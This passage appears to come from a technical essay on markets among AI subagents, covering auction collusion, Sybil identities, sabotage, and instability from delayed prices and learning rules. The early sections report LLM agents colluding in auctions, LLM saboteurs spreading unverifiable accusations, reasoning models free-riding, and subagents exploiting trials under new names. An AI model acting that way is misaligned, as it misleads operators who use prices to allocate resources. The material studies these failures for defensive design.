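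The operator can make first-price auctions more competitive by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose both bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.40. Each bidder's estimate of the profit from bidding 0.30 still dates from when they both bid it, so they tend to drift back to 0.30. If they are told the lowest winning bid, each can calculate that 0.30 would now lose and lower its estimate. In the simulations, this information raised bids to highly competitive levels. Adding a third bidder also raised prices but did not eliminate the collusion.

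These results come from one family of simple learners. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the setup with language models. Two models bid against each other in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same amount to both (1, 3.2 or 10). After each auction, they learned whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won. The paper reports that the models colluded in these auctions, as they had when setting prices. Since they had the same information that made Q-learning competitive, revealing the winning bid may not be enough to prevent collusion among language models.

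Low bids do less direct harm in an internal market than in advertising, because the operator does not depend on the revenue. If two copies value a slice equally, it makes no difference which one wins. But a price of 0.24 for something worth 1 would mislead an operator that uses prices to decide whether to buy more machines. In a payment chain, two colluding buyers can also leave their supplier with too little income, as a single buyer would.

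### One controller behind many bidders

The usual remedies for weak competition rely on counting bidders, so they fail if one controller can pose as several, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the operator requires at least two checkers before it runs an auction. A checker with no rival can register a second name, bid $0.01 under one and nothing under the other, and buy the coder's work for almost nothing.

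Trials for newcomers are equally easy to exploit. If every new subagent starts with 5 credits, a useless one can spend them, go bankrupt and return under a new name, collecting 100 credits over twenty names. Miller and Drexler saw the same weakness in voting. They wrote that a rule of "one object, one vote" would immediately create vast numbers of objects with no purpose except to vote.

A larger market does not necessarily solve this. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) analyses a market for bundles of indivisible goods in which a single identity gains less from misreporting as the number of participants grows. Nag proves that this protection extends to controllers of multiple identities only if each controller's share of all identities shrinks toward zero. A controller that keeps a fixed share, say a tenth, can still profit from coordinated false reports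 however large the market becomes. Treating every identity fairly also does not guarantee that the controllers are treated fairly.

Nag's remedy is to make each identity cost more than a controller can gain from it. In an internal market, honest newcomers would also have to pay such a fee, and they have the fewest credits.

An operator that creates all its subagents can avoid the fee by recording who controls whom. The danger returns if subagents may create children, as in Hayek4, or if the operator admits agents from outside. The operator could then count each family of subagents as one bidder with a single starting budget, but it would still have to recognize copies that use separate accounts and behave alike.

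### Sabotage in a market with a mediator

Some participants may set out to damage the market rather than profit from it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. When an agent received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents to care only about their own point totals.

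In one experiment, researchers added simple programs that always cheated: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 participants were cheaters. The agents could always message each other, and each run added a different set of rules.

| Rules added | Honest agents' average total |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 1,352 |
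| Automatic monitoring, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

The mediator was part of the simulation software. If both sides handed it a trade, it exchanged the goods so that neither could cheat. It charged nothing, and agents used it for 58% of trades. It raised the total by 29% over having no added rules, while automatic monitoring, which is closest to an operator's audit, raised it by about 7%.

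Letting agents pay to punish others worked badly because agents left the expense to someone else. More reasoning may not make agents contribute more. Ng and Shen cite 2025 experiments on shared projects by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which traditional language models contributed at rates of 69% to 94%. Reasoning models from OpenAI's now outdated o1 and o3 series contributed at rates of only 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way toward free-riding.

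Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, trying six successive versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The final version lowered honest agents' total by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. These saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages that combined a real trade with an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made 766 proposals meant to waste other agents' time and goods. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The market did not collapse, because honest agents that still trusted each other could trade safely through the mediator.

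The 13.3% figure compares clever saboteurs with crude cheaters, so it does not measure the full harm of having saboteurs rather than none. Ng and Shen's first set of instructions raised honest agents' total by 14%, which they attribute to the extra trade the saboteurs provided. They ran each version only once, so chance could account for part of either result.

An internal market could use a similar mediator to hold a buyer's credits until the seller delivers. In this simulation, every unit of a good was equally useful, so only delivery mattered, but a coding subagent can deliver a fix on time that does not work. The operator could also stop bidders from messaging each other, a defence that Ng and Shen did not test. Saboteurs could then spread accusations only through the work itself.

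### Low value and delayed value

An operator can read every log and delete any subagent, which may reduce its need for these protections. Lenat did roughly this with EURISKO. While the program designed fleets for a naval war game, he went through its rules after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removed those he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit. His inspections caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time, but they also took a lot of expert judgement, which a market is supposed to save.

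Deciding which subagent to delete is harder than deleting it. Suppose an indexer spends 40 credits organizing documents, which then saves 2 credits on every later task. After 10 tasks, it appears to have wasted 20 credits. It breaks even after 20 tasks, and after 100 it has saved the operator a net 160 credits. An auditor who saw only its accounts after the tenth task couldn't distinguish it from a subagent that earns without contributing.

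Work that matters only occasionally is even harder to judge. Hayek4 removed agents that had been inactive for about 100 tasks. A subagent that repairs a fault occurring in one task out of 500 has an 82% chance of having nothing to do in its first 100 tasks. The monitor in Ng and Shen's test had a similar weakness, because it flagged any agent that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds.

The operator can measure a subagent's contribution directly by running tasks with and without it. For the searcher at the start of this section, which raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, about 80 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If a subagent raises the rate from 80% to 82%, the same test needs about 6,000 runs of each kind. The test can also mislead when subagents duplicate each other. If two checkers catch the same faults, removing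 either one alone changes nothing, and an operator who removes both because of these results loses all the checking.

Miller and Drexler proposed leaving these decisions to investors inside the market. A subagent with spare credits could pay for the index in return for a share of the later savings, while the operator rewards only finished work. Lenat had to protect his judges from interference, but the operator doesn't have to protect investors, because they lose their own money when they back useless projects. Hayek4's parents were simple investors, since they funded their children and shared the profits. But an investor has to predict which work will eventually be profitable, and language models still have trouble predicting whether they can finish their current task.

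## Oscillation and chaos from delayed information

Subagents that do useful work and bid honestly can still make a market oscillate if they act on old information. Suppose 100 subagents share two equal pools of processors, and each sees how busy the pools were one second ago. When pool 1 is less busy, subagents start moving to it. They keep moving there for a second after it becomes the busier pool, because their information is out of date. Then they start moving to pool 2, and the same thing happens there.

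Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who later helped to build Spawn, published a model of oscillation and chaos from delayed information in 1988. They used the term "computational ecosystem" for a collection of programs that compete for resources without central control. The model is simple enough to show how much delay such a system can tolerate.

### The Huberman–Hogg model

Huberman and Hogg restate the model in a chapter of *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (Nadel and Stein, 1993). A fraction f of the agents uses resource 1 and the rest use resource 2. The resources have payoffs G₁ and G₂, such as the speed at which they complete a task, and each payoff depends on how many agents use the resource. The fraction f changes according to

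df/dt = α(ρ(f(t − τ)) − f).

The rate α is how often each agent reconsiders its choice, on average. In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman specify that agents reconsider at random and independently, each with probability αΔt in a short interval Δt. At α = 1 per second, each agent reconsiders once a second on average, but the agents don't all do so at the same moment.

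The function ρ is the probability that an agent prefers resource 1 when it reconsiders. If f is 0.7 and ρ is 0.2, 70% of the agents that reconsider come from resource 1 and 20% choose it, so at α = 1, f falls at a rate of 0.5 per second. Agents see the payoffs as they were a time τ ago, so ρ depends on f(t − τ). The final −f has no delay because it is based on the fraction of agents on resource 1 now.

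Agents also misjudge the payoffs. Each perceived payoff has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, which covers mistaken estimates, program bugs and communication errors. The probability of choosing resource 1 is then

ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)],

where erf, the error function, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Equal payoffs give ρ = ½. If resource 1 is better by 2σ, an agent chooses it 92% of the time. Without any error, every agent that reconsiders picks the resource that was better a time τ ago.

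The equation describes the average behaviour of a large population. It leaves out random fluctuations, which shrink as the number of agents grows, so a market with a dozen subagents would be noisier than the equation predicts.

### How much delay causes oscillation

At a fixed point, ρ(f) equals f, so as many agents join resource 1 as leave it. Suppose that ρ falls with slope −k there, which means that one more percentage point of agents on resource 1 lowers the probability of choosing it by k points. A small displacement u from the fixed point then changes according to

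du/dt = −αu(t) − αk u(t − τ).

Both terms push the system back toward the fixed point if there is no delay. With a delay, the second term responds to the system's displacement a time τ earlier. If the displacement has changed sign since then, this term pushes the system further from the fixed point.

The border between stability and instability is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, such as u = cos ωt. Substituting this into the equation and comparing the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

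cos ωτ = −1/k and sin ωτ = ω/(αk).

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, so ω = α√(k² − 1), and the critical delay is

τ = arccos(−1/k) / (α√(k² − 1)).

A cosine cannot be less than −1, so the first condition has no solution when k is below 1, and the system settles at any delay. When k is above 1, the system oscillates once the delay exceeds the critical value.

In the example with two equal pools, payoffs of −f and −(1 − f) make each pool worse in proportion to its load, and the fixed point is an even split. With σ = 0.1 and α = 1 per second, the slope k is 1/(σ√π), or about 5.6, and the critical delay is about 0.3 seconds. Oscillations begin at that delay, with a period of about 1.1 seconds.

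Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, derived the same formula for customers who choose between two queues and see their lengths after a delay. With 10 arrivals per unit of time and an average service time of 1, k is 5 and the critical delay is about 0.36. In their numerical solution, the queue lengths settled at a delay of 0.34 and kept oscillating at 0.4. The critical delay fell as the arrival rate rose, making busier systems less stable. They also proved that once the delay passes the critical value, increasing it further never makes the queues stable again.

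### Better perception, less stability

More accurate agents make the system less stable. The table shows the effect of changing σ in the example with two pools.

| Error in perceived payoffs (σ) | Slope k | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3 | 0.15 seconds |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.31 seconds |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.73 seconds |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.1 seconds |
| above 0.56 | below 1 | stable at any delay |

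A small difference in load changes few choices when agents can barely tell the pools apart, but when they perceive payoffs precisely, it sends nearly all of them to the pool that used to be emptier. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) examines how the shape of the response curve changes the critical delay.

With perfect perception, k is infinite and the critical delay is zero. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, found the same in a model of network traffic where agents choose routes using a bulletin board of travel times that is updated only periodically. If agents always switch to the better route, traffic oscillates however often the board is updated.

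But the swings may be too small to matter if the delay is short. In the two-pool example with perfect perception, the share on pool 1 keeps falling for a time τ after it passes one half, and reaches ½e^(−ατ) before it starts to rise. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the share moves between 45% and 55%. With a delay of 1 second, it moves between 18% and 82%, and each full cycle takes about 3 seconds. With very long delays, nearly all the agents crowd into one pool and then the other, which doubles the average load an agent experiences.

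Blurred perception also causes misallocation when the resources differ. Suppose pool 1 has twice the capacity, so that its payoff is −f/2. The payoffs are equal when two thirds of the agents use pool 1, but the market settles at about 63% with σ = 0.1 and about 58% with σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the market is stable at any delay, but it permanently underuses the larger pool.

### Regular cycles and chaos

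Pure congestion, in which a resource only gets worse with use, produces regular cycles. This is easiest to see when the delay is long compared with the time agents take to reconsider, because the share then moves from f to ρ(f) once per delay. Since ρ falls with use, a higher share leads to a lower one after one delay and a higher one after two. So if the share is higher after two delays than at the start, it is higher still after four, and so on. It cannot exceed 1, so these values level off, and the market ends up either at a fixed point or alternating between two values. If ρ only falls, a theorem about delay equations also rules out chaos at shorter delays.

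Some resources improve with use before they become crowded. Huberman and Hogg give the example of agents that leave index links in a database for others to use. A language-model server that stores processed text could behave similarly. The first few subagents with related requests would save each other work, and later ones would mostly add to the queue.

Huberman and Hogg modelled this with the payoffs G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 4 + 3f, where f is still the share of agents using resource 1. The payoffs are equal when nobody uses resource 1. Resource 1's advantage rises to 0.75 when 37.5% of agents use it, disappears at 75% and becomes a disadvantage of 1.33 when everyone does. With σ = 0.25, the system settled at short delays, cycled regularly at longer ones and became chaotic at even longer ones. In the unstable cases it spent little time near the best allocation, so performance fell.

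The fixed point is at about f = 0.70, where k is 3.4. By the formula above, oscillation starts at a delay of about 0.57 when α = 1. Youssefmir and Huberman used the same payoffs and found that the motion was chaotic at first when 99% of agents had a delay of 5. The system later settled because agents could switch to more successful strategies. Hogg and Huberman proposed this remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991).

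Chaos is irregular motion produced by fixed rules, in which tiny initial differences grow quickly. A response curve that rises and then falls can produce chaos by stretching and folding. The steep parts of the curve stretch small differences between shares into larger ones, and the peak creates a fold because shares on opposite sides of it can lead to the same result. With Huberman and Hogg's payoffs, for example, agents choose resource 1 about 95% of the time whether they see a share of 20% or 55%.

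The effect is easier to see in a simpler rule with the same kind of hump, where each share is 4 × f × (1 − f) and f is the previous share. Starting from 0.300, the next three values are 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994. Starting from 0.301, they are 0.842, 0.533 and 0.996. After eight steps, the first sequence is at 0.45 and the second at 0.72. The gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.27, roughly doubling per step on average.

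In *Chaos in Ecology*, Hastings, Hom and colleagues (1993) consider this sensitivity to the starting point the best working definition of chaos. The Lyapunov exponent measures this sensitivity as the average exponential rate at which small gaps grow. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos. For the rule above, the exponent is about 0.69 per step, the natural logarithm of 2.

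Chaos and random events can both produce an erratic price record. To tell them apart, the operator can run a simulated copy of the market twice with the same random numbers, changing one bid slightly in the second run. If the market is chaotic, the gap between the two price records grows exponentially until it is as large as the ordinary price swings. If random events cause the irregularity, the two records usually stay close together. The distinction matters because steadier demand from users would calm a market driven by random events, but a chaotic one would remain erratic until the operator changed its rules or its delays.

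### Simulations and long-lived poor states

In 1989, Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman tested the theory in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* by simulating agents. According to Huberman and Hogg's chapter, detailed experiments confirmed many of the theory's predictions but also revealed chaos caused by "overly clever" decision procedures. An agent that tries to compensate for delayed information can therefore make the system worse.

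Extrapolating a trend shows how this can happen. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) considers customers who learn both the length of each queue and how fast it is changing. A certain weight on the rate of change maximizes the tolerable delay. In the example with two pools, the critical delay rises from 0.31 to 0.35 seconds if agents add 0.07 seconds' worth of the reported trend to the reported load, but falls to 0.26 seconds if they add 0.15 seconds' worth. Above about 0.18 seconds' worth, any delay makes the market unstable, because agents react to each other's reactions. Extrapolation therefore helps little in this example, and agents can easily overdo it.

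A market can also settle into a stable but worse allocation. Suppose two servers become more useful as more subagents share them. Server 1 pays 1.2f and server 2 pays 1 − f, where f is the fraction of subagents on server 1, so everyone would earn 1.2 if they all used server 1. If they all start on server 2, they earn 1, and a subagent that moves alone earns almost nothing. With σ = 0.1, about 45% of them would have to be on server 1 before the rest followed.

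Physicists call such a state metastable. It survives small disturbances, but a large enough one ends it. Five of ten subagents might occasionally move by mistake at about the same time and end the state, but with a thousand subagents about 450 would have to do so, which is much less likely. Ceccatto and Huberman predicted in *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989) that the time a system spends in such a poor state grows exponentially with the number of agents.

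A metastable state looks healthy, since prices are steady and no subagent can gain by moving alone. Fresher information doesn't get the subagents out of it, because they are already right about their current payoffs. The operator can move a large group to server 1 at once, or subsidize server 1 until enough subagents have switched, but the operator first has to find out that the other state is better.

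### How auctions change the delay

The Huberman–Hogg model has payoffs but no prices or budgets, so its agents never pay for the crowding they cause or run out of credits. Its results therefore apply to a compute market only to the extent that bidding doesn't change the information delay or the steepness of the agents' response.

Prices can make oscillation more likely if subagents see them late. Suppose the operator charges each pool's users a price equal to its load. This doubles the difference in payoff between the pools, so k rises from 5.6 to 11.3 and the critical delay falls from 0.31 to 0.15 seconds. A congestion charge based on old measurements could have this effect even if its average level is right.

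An auction avoids part of the delay because a bid is conditional. A subagent that bids 8 for a slice doesn't need to know the current price, since it loses if the price is higher. The auction sets the price from current bids. However, a subagent that must first decide which of several auctions to enter, as Spawn's tasks did, still relies on earlier prices. A single auction for interchangeable processors, like Google's pooled markets, removes much of this delay.

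Budgets can make subagents respond less sharply to price changes. If a subagent spends a fixed income on processor time, a 10% rise in the price reduces its purchase by about 9%, but a subagent that always picks the cheaper pool may move all its work over a 1% price difference. Differences in how much bidders value processor time also help, because a rising price then drives them out one at a time. This may partly explain why Spawn's average prices stayed fairly steady.

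Fixed time slices add delay. Spawn closed bidding late, so the bids were recent, but a new task still had to wait for a machine to become available. In one test with six machines and 60-second slices, a new task won its first slice after 75 seconds. In a simulation with 36 machines and 15-second slices, the wait was 8 seconds. The two networks also differed in size and layout, so the slice length may not explain the whole difference in waiting time.

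Savings can let a subagent keep buying compute after its circumstances change. Waldspurger and colleagues gave a high-priority task a large income for 700 seconds. The task won its first slice after 155 seconds, then used about 60% of the machine time until roughly 200 seconds after the income stopped, presumably because it had saved some of its credits. An operator that cuts a subagent's income may therefore see no change in demand for several auctions, and may cut too far.

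Payment chains are even slower, since a change in the final reward reaches the first subagent of a five-step bucket brigade only in the fifth run. Language models add a further delay because they need time to decide. If a subagent takes 20 seconds to read a task and work out its bid, it acts on prices at least 20 seconds old, even if the price feed is instantaneous. Pender and colleagues make a similar point about amusement parks, where visitors need time to walk to a ride after checking its waiting time.

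### Slower switching, random timing and fresher data

The critical delay is inversely proportional to α, so a market tolerates older information when subagents switch more slowly. In the two-pool example, increasing the average time between reconsiderations from 1 second to 5 raises the critical delay from 0.31 to 1.6 seconds. But subagents then also respond more slowly to real changes. If a pool fails, 5% of its users are still waiting there after 3 seconds with the 1-second average, and after 15 seconds with the 5-second average.

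The operator can also discourage switches that gain little. Fischer and Vöcking prove that traffic converges to an equilibrium if agents switch with a probability that depends on the size of the advantage, provided the bulletin board is updated often enough. They also show that old information and travel times that rise steeply with traffic make oscillation hard to avoid. A charge for switching has a similar effect. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, gave agents different switching costs and found that this could stabilize the system with nearly optimal payoffs under certain conditions.

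The Huberman–Hogg model already includes random timing, and a market without it can be unstable even with no delay. Suppose all the subagents in the two-pool example reconsider at the same moment, using up-to-date loads. If 51% of them are on pool 1, that share changes to 44% after the next round, then to 79%, almost zero and almost 100%. If only a random fraction of subagents reconsiders in each round, the market settles as long as that fraction is below 2/(1 + k), which is 30% here.

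This is consistent with Regev and Nisan's finding that clearing offers in batches steadied prices, because a batch auction accounts for all the bids when it sets the price. The problem arises when many subagents choose a pool at the same time without accounting for each other's choices.

The operator can shorten τ directly by measuring loads more often, sending the measurements to every subagent at once, and calculating bids with ordinary code instead of waiting for a language model. Better data may also reduce σ, which makes the response steeper, so the operator should check that the gain in speed outweighs this effect. In the two-pool example, halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cancels the benefit of halving the delay.

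Smoothing the data has mixed effects. Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and Caballero extended the Huberman–Hogg model to more agents and resources and found that an exponential filter, which gives recent measurements the most weight, made the response more stable. But Pender and colleagues proved that queues can oscillate when customers see a moving average, because an average includes old data. In the two-pool example, an exponential filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds lowers the critical delay from 0.31 to 0.26 seconds, while constants of 1 and 5 seconds raise it to 0.40 and 1.3 seconds. A short filter adds delay without flattening the response much, so smoothing load figures only slightly may start the oscillation it was meant to prevent.

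## Instability from learning and price-update rules

Subagents that see exact, current loads can still overshoot if their choices change too much each round, as with the two pools whose users all reconsidered at the same moment. A price that the operator adjusts can overshoot in the same way. Learning methods and price rules often update everything simultaneously once per round, and the size of each update determines whether an error shrinks or grows.

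### Learners that overcorrect

In multiplicative weights, a standard learning method, each subagent keeps a weight for every option and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.1, each credit of cost reduces an option's weight by 10%.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, applied this method to a large population that chooses between two roads. The same mathematics fits two pools of processors. Suppose each subagent on pool 1 adds α to the cost for everyone there, and each subagent on pool 2 adds β. If a share x of N subagents uses pool 1, the costs are αNx and βN(1 − x), and the next share is

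x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where a = (α + β) N ln(1/(1 − ε)) and b = β/(α + β). The pools cost the same when x = b, so b is the fixed point. The number a measures how strongly the population reacts to a difference in cost.

The rule is simpler when written for the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which fall by a(x − b) each round. Suppose the share is a small distance u from b. Near b, a small change in the log-odds changes the share by b(1 − b) times as much, so the distance after one round is

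u × (1 − ab(1 − b)).

The distance shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires ab(1 − b) to be below 2. For two equal pools, b is ½, so a must be below 8. The table shows the share on pool 1 over time, starting at 60%.

| Round | a = 5 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 36% |
| 2 | 51% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% |
| 5 | 50% | 16% |
| Long run | 50% | alternates between 14% and 86% |

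Adding subagents can push a market over the limit even if they all learn in the same way, because a larger population creates larger cost differences and the subagents respond to these with larger steps. If ε is 0.1 and each subagent adds 0.1 credits to the cost of its pool, the limit is about 380 subagents, so a market with 300 settles and one with 400 keeps swinging.

### Chaos with unequal pools

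Equal pools produce at most a two-step cycle, because overshoots in the two directions are symmetric. If pool 1 is larger, the costs might be equal when it has, for example, 70% of the subagents. Its log-odds then rise by nearly 0.7a in one round when it is almost empty, but fall by only about 0.3a when it is almost full. One jump up can therefore take two or more rounds to undo, and pool 1's share does not generally return to where it started.

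At a = 20, the share settles into a cycle of 13%, almost 100% and 97%. At a = 16, its path is irregular, and a starting share of 60.0% leads to 62% after 12 rounds, while 60.1% leads to 47%.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any unequal split, a large enough value of a produces a cycle of length three. By a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke, a rule of this kind with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length, and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly approach each other and separate. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos. Irregular paths therefore exist, but a typical market may still follow a regular cycle, as the one at a = 20 does.

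### Correct averages and high costs

The share x averages exactly b in the long run, however widely it swings. Its log-odds change by −a(x − b) each round. Because the log-odds stay within bounds, their average change per round must approach zero, so the average of x must approach b.

An operator that tracks average use would therefore see a perfectly balanced market. The average cost, relative to the best possible, is

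1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b)).

When a = 10 in the example, each pool has half the subagents on average, but the average cost is 50% higher than with a steady even split. When a = 20, nearly all the subagents crowd into one pool and then the other, and the cost is 97% higher. The price of anarchy in this game is 1 because its only equilibrium is also its best allocation, but that guarantee doesn't apply to a market that never reaches equilibrium. The problem would show up in the variance of the loads.

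The swings can also occur in small populations. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a widely used variant failed to settle, and both did worse than simple greedy choices.

### How common non-convergence is

Learning can fail to settle even in very small games. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that two players learning rock-paper-scissors can behave chaotically. In their abstract, quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they describe this as the first demonstration of chaos from learning in a basic two-person game.

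In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer generated two-player games at random and found that learning converged in some, cycled in others and became chaotic in the rest. Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended this to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). For games with many possible actions, they calculated the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable fixed point. That range shrinks to zero as the number of players grows without limit, so they suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

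These results apply only loosely to compute markets. In a random game, an opponent's move may help or hurt a player with no consistent pattern, whereas crowding in a market reliably makes a resource less attractive. Subagents therefore tend to move away from crowded resources, although the two-pool example shows that the market can overcorrect.

Auctions without budgets look more promising. Gradient learning, in which each bidder repeatedly moves its bids in the direction that would raise its profit, converges well in simulated first-price auctions. This was puzzling because, as *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) explains, these auctions violate the usual mathematical conditions for convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) addresses convergence of the bids themselves, which is stronger than convergence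 of their average. But its two-bidder example uses infinitely small steps, so an operator cannot use it to determine how large a real step can be. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves convergence at explicit rates for bidders that, in the long run, could not have gained by consistently replacing one of their bids with another.

### Bidders that pace their budgets

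Budgets make convergence harder. A bidder with one budget for many auctions usually paces itself by bidding a fraction of each item's value. It lowers the fraction when it spends too fast and raises it when it spends too slowly. But its spending also depends on its rivals' fractions, which are changing at the same time.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) found in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* that automated bidders with a required return on spending can cycle or settle into different states depending on where they start. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) shows that such bidders can also reproduce the behaviour of Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for remaining chaotic over a broad range of settings.

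In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) studied whether such swings hurt the bidders. They measured regret, the gap between what a bidder earned and the most it could have earned within its budget if it had known all rival bids in advance. They proved that in second-price auctions, a bidder whose fraction varies a lot must have high regret. In simulations with only three bidders, two common families of pacing methods kept cycling, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

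They also proved that no efficient bidding method can guarantee low regret for every bidder while keeping them all within their limits. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm exists for a class of problems called PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria in general. The result holds even if a central coordinator chooses all the fractions, so an operator can't avoid this limitation by writing every bidder's code.

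The operator of an internal market cares about total value, so its subagents' regret matters only indirectly. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Gaitonde and colleagues that guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare, accounting for budgets, when all bidders use gradient-based pacing. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the market never settles. The operator can also watch the bidding fractions for large swings, which are easier to observe than regret.

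### Prices that follow excess demand

A posted price can overshoot even if the buyers don't learn. The simplest rule changes the price in proportion to excess demand, the amount that buyers want minus the amount available. Economists call this process tâtonnement.

Suppose an operator has 60 slices of compute per round and subagents want 100 − 10p of them at price p, so the market clears at 4 credits. After each round, the operator changes the price by h times the excess demand, 40 − 10p. This multiplies the gap between the price and the clearing price by 1 − 10h each round. With h = 0.05, a price of 5 moves to 4.5 and then 4.25. With h = 0.25, a price of 4.4 moves to 3.4, then 4.9, then 2.65. The price converges only if h is below 0.2.

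The largest safe h depends on how sharply demand responds to price, which the operator may not know and which can change. If the subagents became twice as responsive, it would fall to 0.1.

In theory, adjusting prices continuously can be stable where adjusting them in separate steps is not. *General Equilibrium as a Topological Field Theory* (2012) notes this difference but points out that the unstable models change all prices simultaneously and publicly. An internal market that posts new prices for every resource once per round also changes them all simultaneously and publicly.

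### Ethereum's fee rule

Ethereum runs a compute market of this kind. It is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, that also runs programs. Every computer in the network repeats the computations, so capacity is scarce. Users buy it in units called gas, and the network processes their transactions in blocks, about one every 12 seconds.

Ethereum sold this capacity by first-price auction until August 2021, when it introduced a base fee that changes after every block:

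new fee = old fee × (1 + d × (gas used − target) / target).

The step size d is one eighth and the maximum block size is twice the target. A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%.

Suppose a 1% rise in the fee near the clearing price cuts gas use by η%. A small percentage error in the fee is then multiplied by 1 − dη after each block, so the fee can settle only if dη is below 2. With d at one eighth, η must be below 16, but it can easily exceed that when users value computation at about the same price.

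In an example from *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021), a block holds 1,000 transactions and the target is 500. Before each block, 3,000 users arrive who value a transaction at evenly spaced amounts between 200 and 230. The clearing price is 225. A 1% rise would exclude 225 of the 500 users willing to pay that price, or 45%, so η is 45. The fee keeps jumping between a level that nearly everyone will pay and one that almost nobody will, so the blocks alternate between full and nearly empty.

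Leonardos and colleagues proved that for any step size, some distribution of users' values makes the fee chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense. Larger steps, heavier demand and more similar values make chaos more likely. But the fee always moves toward the clearing price and can overshoot by at most one step, so it ends up within 12.5% of that price, or between about 197 and 253 in the example.

Measurements from the first weeks agreed with the theory. In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) examined 450 consecutive blocks with fairly stable demand. The fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of Ethereum's currency unit), while block sizes swung between empty and full. Across the whole dataset, 24% of blocks were more than 95% full.

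Average use was still close to the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, proved that if the fee does not settle, average block size exceeds the target, but by no more than about 6%. The excess arises because a full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or 0.984, so full blocks have to be slightly more common to keep the fee from drifting down. The measured excess was about 2.9% before Ethereum changed how it creates blocks in 2022, and 2.0% afterward. A rule that multiplies the fee by 1.125 after a full block and divides it by 1.125 after an empty one would meet the target exactly on average.

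An operator should be careful about copying this design, because Ethereum can meet its target on average only by allowing blocks up to twice the target size. A group of processors has the same room above its target only if it normally leaves half its capacity idle. If the operator aims for 90% use, busy rounds cannot make up for empty ones, and unmet demand has to wait.

### Smaller steps and slower prices

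Halving the step size lets a price rule stay stable when demand is twice as sensitive to price, but it also slows the rule's response to real changes in demand. In August 2021, the average price that Ethereum users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks when a popular digital collectible went on sale. The base fee takes 30 full blocks to rise 33-fold with steps of one eighth and 58 with steps of one sixteenth.

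Reijsbergen and colleagues simulated a rule with a variable step size. If the last eight blocks were between 25% and 75% full on average, the rule cut the step size by 5%, and otherwise it added 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the share of blocks that were more than 95% full.

| Step size | Stable demand | Demand burst | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 15.0% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| 12.5% | 21.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
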